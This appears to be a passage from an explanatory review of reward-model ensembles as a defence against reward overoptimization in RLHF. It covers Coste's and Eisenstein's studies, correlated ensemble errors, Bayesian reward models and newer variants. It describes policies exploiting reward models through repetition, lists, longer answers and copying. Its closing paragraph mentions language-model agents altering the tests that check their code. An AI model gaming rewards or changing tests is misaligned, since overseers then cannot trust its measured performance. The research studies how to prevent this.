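The difference makes sense because the KL penalty grows whenever the policy moves away from its starting point, whether the answers are getting better or worse, while UWO's deduction grows only where the members disagree. Under UWO, the policy can still move freely toward answers that all the members score highly. Gao and colleagues had found a KL penalty no better than stopping early when used with a single reward model. In Coste's experiments, the penalty has less overoptimization to prevent because the ensemble already removes much of the incentive to exploit any one member.

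The sample answers show what overoptimization of a single reward model looked like. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, a policy trained with PPO against one reward model began with a network of servers and then started five sentences with "It is the cloud that." Two of them contained the words "It is the cloud that is the future of technology," and the answer broke off in the middle of the second. Coste and colleagues attribute such answers to a reward model that favours length regardless of content. The UWO policy did give an analogy, comparing the cloud to a modern library, but it also kept repeating that users can "access the data quickly and easily." Some milder repetition therefore remained, even though UWO had prevented overoptimization by the gold model's scores.

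### Varying the conditions

Coste and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward models from 7M to 1.3B parameters and, separately, the amount of preference data for the 44M proxies. Ensembles improved on single models across both ranges, so a developer can combine them with a larger reward model or more labels. The 1.3B result is the most useful because those proxies are nearly as large as the 1.4B policy. At that size, the gap between ensembles and single models in PPO became clearer when training was extended from 3,000 to 6,000 steps.

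Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while adding a fifth member usually changed little. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well, and Coste and colleagues suggest that it may not need tuning. That holds for reward models with scores on a similar scale, since the effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale.

They also raised the share of flipped labels to 35%, and the ensembles kept their advantage. Two annotators who each mislabeled 35% of pairs would agree on only 54.5% of them, below the range for real annotators.

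Finally, they extended PPO to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 KL penalty, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping, and say performance would seem to stay close to optimal however far optimization goes. These claims go further than the experiment, because the KL penalty was on throughout and discourages the policy from moving ever further from its starting point. In the shorter runs without a penalty, the cautious ensembles still overoptimized somewhat, so the stability came from using ensembles and the penalty together.

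### Disagreement during training

If a policy trained on the mean gains reward by exploiting individual members, the members' scores for its answers should spread further apart as training goes on. Coste and colleagues tested this by tracking the variance among the 44M proxies during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started low and almost tripled under mean optimization, but rose only slightly under UWO. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold under mean optimization, but only about 20% under UWO with $\lambda = 0.1$. Adding the KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

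Mean optimization doesn't reward disagreement, yet the policy drifted toward answers on which the members disagreed, as it would if it were finding answers that one of them overrated. Some of this rise in disagreement could also come from the policy moving away from the training data, where the members' scores would spread apart even without exploitation. The small rise under UWO is less surprising, because UWO subtracts variance from the reward. It confirms that a fairly small $\lambda$ is enough to control disagreement. But a policy can also keep the variance low by finding answers that all five members overrate by the same amount, and UWO deducts nothing for those.

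## Errors that ensembles share, and the methods that followed

Suppose an answer deserves a score of 1 and all five members of an ensemble score it at 5. The mean and minimum are both 5, and because the variance is zero, UWO also gives 5 for any value of $\lambda$. If only one member had overrated the answer, the minimum and UWO would have removed most of its advantage. Here they remove none of it, so a policy in training will move toward such answers. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, and the members of Coste's ensembles shared their pretrained weights and preference labels.

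### A test on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, ran the main test of this problem at about the same time as Coste's work. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tune ensemble combines five reward models that share a pretraining seed, as those in Coste's ensembles did. A pretrain ensemble combines five with different pretraining seeds, so they also learned from different samples of the pretraining text.

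Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, used preference data from human annotators. In the third, the reward model scored summaries for factual consistency with their sources. A larger T5 reward model evaluated the results. Because it was trained on the same data as the smaller reward models and might share their errors, Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare the answers for the first two tasks.

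The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on the summarization pairs averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Each model's picks also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining seed than from models that did not, which suggests that models with the same pretraining overrate some of the same answers. This gap in scores did not disappear at larger sizes.

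Pretrain ensembles did better as a result. With the largest reward models on summarization, the answers that a pretrain ensemble selected in best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tune ensembles and 85.3% for single reward models. The 2.7-point gain over fine-tune ensembles is expensive, since a developer has to pretrain five models to get it.

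Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n (BoN) sampling and caused clear overoptimization: the larger model's score fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the reward models were the smallest size. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more overoptimization than the T5 scores did, so a grader trained on the same preferences can understate it.

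Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the answers themselves and found habits that even pretrain ensembles had not prevented:

- In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and the longest passage they had in common with the post doubled too. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both.
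- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, under every member. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary. Optimization can move the policy into regions where every member extrapolates the same pattern and errs in the same direction.

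### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they differ on how much overoptimization remains. Coste and colleagues used ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They eliminated overoptimization in BoN with WCO or UWO, and in PPO by also adding a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues still saw it in many reinforcement learning runs with the same kind of ensemble, and they describe their conclusions as more negative than Coste's.

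The source of the labels is probably the most important difference. Coste's gold model both labels the training pairs and grades the results, so if it passes on a bias to the proxies, such as a preference for long answers, that bias can't show up as overoptimization. Eisenstein's human labels contained such biases, and measuring length and format directly showed how the policies had exploited them.

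The combining rule may explain a little more. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits in policies trained on the mean, a rule that had also overoptimized in Coste's noisy BoN runs. A more cautious rule might have helped with the lists, because two of the five members pushed the policy toward them less. It probably would not have helped with length, which grew under every member. In Eisenstein's wider comparisons, the rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

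The studies also applied different amounts of optimization pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues took readings along a single run. Eisenstein objects that a policy partway through a run may not have reached the highest reward available at that KL distance. In BoN, however, Coste applied more pressure, sampling up to 12,500 answers (about 8.4 nats by the standard formula) against Eisenstein's maximum of 64 (about 3.2 nats). Since all these conditions changed at once, the results can't show how much each one contributed.

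### How many models an ensemble is worth

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the cost of shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply it to $J$ reward models whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error $\bar e$ of their mean score then has variance $\sigma^2/J_{\mathrm{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

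is the number of independent models that would do equally well. Five models with $\rho = 0.5$ count as about 1.7. Ten count as 1.8, and no number of them will ever count as more than 2. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would make the original five worth 2.8, so a developer gains more from making the members different than from adding further copies.

Selection makes the remaining error more harmful, because the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one that the ensemble overrates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and average zero for each prompt, Afrin and Shihab show that the best of $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most

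$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\log K}$$

For $\sigma = 1$ and Coste's 12,500 answers, the limit is 4.3 points for a single reward model. With five models, it falls to 1.9 if their errors are independent, but is still 3.4 if $\rho = 0.5$.

Could a developer at least detect the shared part by watching how much the members disagree? Write each member's error as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

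$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The common error $c$ appears in the first expression but not the second, because it raises every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Members can therefore agree closely when all of them are wrong, and they can also disagree a lot even though their mean is accurate.

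No statistic calculated from an ensemble's scores can, by itself, reveal an error that every member shares. If five members each give an answer a 5, the answer may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 1 and every member has overrated it by 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them, including the minimum and the variance, is also the same. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a fact check, or further assumptions about the errors.

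The errors of real reward models seem to be strongly correlated. In an audit that drew on five models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four of them counted as only about 1.5 independent models. The true number may be higher, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error that all four models share.

A second audit used school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. Averaging the scores of five reward models selected a correct solution for 10% of the 120 test problems. Taking the minimum score and applying an uncertainty penalty each selected one for 11%, a difference well within the margin of error. Over a third of the problems had at least one correct solution among their 32 candidates. Ensembles beat single reward models by about three percentage points on average. The small model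 that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

### Collecting new preferences during training

New preference labels are one kind of outside evidence. Coste and colleagues had left open how well ensembles would work if developers kept collecting them. Robert Kirk, one of Coste's co-authors, studied this question with Lorenz Wolf and Mirco Musolesi. In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues had the current policy answer 1,000 instructions twice, labelled the pairs of answers with the gold model, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it.

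Pooling the preference data from every round and training one reward model on all of it was both the simplest way to use the new labels and the most effective. Averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one alone, and averaging their weights did about as well as averaging their scores. When the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, both the mean and WCO ensembles improved substantially and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round.

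Unlike the members of Coste's ensembles, the members of these came from different rounds and had learned from the answers of different policies, so an early member scored answers unlike any in its training data. The KL penalty was also a hundred times smaller than the one in Coste's best PPO runs. The results show that old reward models add little once their data is in the pool, but not whether five reward models trained on the pooled data with different seeds would do better than one.

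Iteration itself helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive under every way of combining the data. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every method left a small amount of overoptimization. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to rescue with a better reward model, and restarting each round from the supervised policy was the most reliable choice.

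### Coste's follow-up: Bayesian reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues had called for uncertainty estimates that account for how far an answer lies from the training data. Coste's next paper on reward models, with Yang and colleagues, tests one that comes from a single reward model rather than from disagreement between several.

The method starts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each large weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Ordinary training ends with one value for each of these new weights. Yang and colleagues then apply a Laplace approximation, which treats those values as the peak of a bell curve over all the values the weights might have taken. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would fit the preference data much worse, and wide where the data hardly constrain the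 weights. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of this curve and $g$ measures how fast the score of a given answer changes with each weight, the variance of that score is

$$\Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g(x,y)$$

If a single weight has a variance of 0.01, an answer whose score changes by 3 points per unit of that weight has a score variance of 0.09, and one whose score changes by 30 points has a score variance of 9. The second score is less certain because it depends more strongly on a weight that the training data didn't pin down. The policy's reward is then the ordinary score minus $k\Lambda$ or $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$, much as in UWO.

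Yang and colleagues tested this in Coste's BoN setting. The gold score of a single ordinary reward model fell at the far end of the range, and the uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and applying the penalty to each member of an ensemble did better still. Their paper's conclusion mentions similar gains in RLHF, but the paper reports results for the method only in BoN.

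The combined version adds the members' variances as if their errors were independent. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 would have three times the variance calculated this way, by Afrin and Shihab's formula. A larger $k$ can make up for that if the correlation is about the same for every answer, but not if the members' errors coincide mainly on the answers a policy learns to exploit.

In principle, the method can penalize an answer that all five members overrate if the answer is unlike the training data. It protects less against a bias in the labels, because more labels with the same bias only make the reward model more certain.

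### Cheaper and newer variants

Much of the later work tries to get the benefit of an ensemble without running several reward models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses one network with three output layers and takes the lowest of the three scores. In PPO with a 1.3B proxy and a 6.7B gold model, this matched a full ensemble of three while using less memory and training time. Because the three scores share almost all of one network, the result may also mean that the full ensemble was not very diverse. An ensemble of three is also a weak baseline, since Coste and colleagues had found four members noticeably better.

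Weight averaged reward models (WARM) average the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build a variant inside one model by copying its feed-forward layers into eight "experts", training these on preference data and merging them back into one. On their hardware, an ensemble of four took four times as long as a single reward model to score a batch, while the merged model took no longer than the single one.

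In PPO, the better versions of the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or any of Coste's three rules, though their scores still declined after peaking. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the final answers, the best version beat the mean ensemble in 22% of comparisons, lost 18%, and tied the rest. It won by wider margins against UWO and WCO, so the mean was the strongest of the three rules in this test. Fu and Xue note that ensembles and WARM can remain vulnerable when the original reward models share a bias.

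Other researchers have changed how training uses the uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) multiply the KL penalty for each answer by the variance among ten reward models and leave the score unchanged, so that the policy can move more freely where the models agree. Policies trained this way varied less in quality from run to run. To motivate the method, they show that ten identically configured reward models gave the same answer widely different scores. Some of that spread may be harmless, since each model can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt.

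In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one reward model to predict a range of quantiles for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range signals an unreliable score, and the policy update gives that answer less weight. On three datasets of rated answers, the scores the model marked as most reliable were more accurate than those picked out by competing methods, including ensembles. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only prediction accuracy, and they leave broader tests in RLHF to future work. They also warn that the calibration may fail if the policy moves far from the training data.

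The worst-case idea also works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but it also overoptimizes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers that all of them give a reasonably high probability. Coste and colleagues had rejected splitting the data because each ensemble member would learn from less of it, and PEPO does get worse with too many parts. With two or three parts, its win rate against the starting model rose and then held steady, while DPO's rose and then fell. PEPO's best win rate with a Llama 8B model was 76%, compared with 71% and 70% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. PEPO's mathematical guarantee covers only the case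 where prompts and answers form a finite list and the policy can set each probability separately.

These methods all deal with errors in a score learned from preferences. Language-model agents can also hack rewards that come from a program, for example by altering the tests meant to check their code. Running the same tests five times would not help, because the runs' errors have a correlation of 1, so five runs provide no more information than one.
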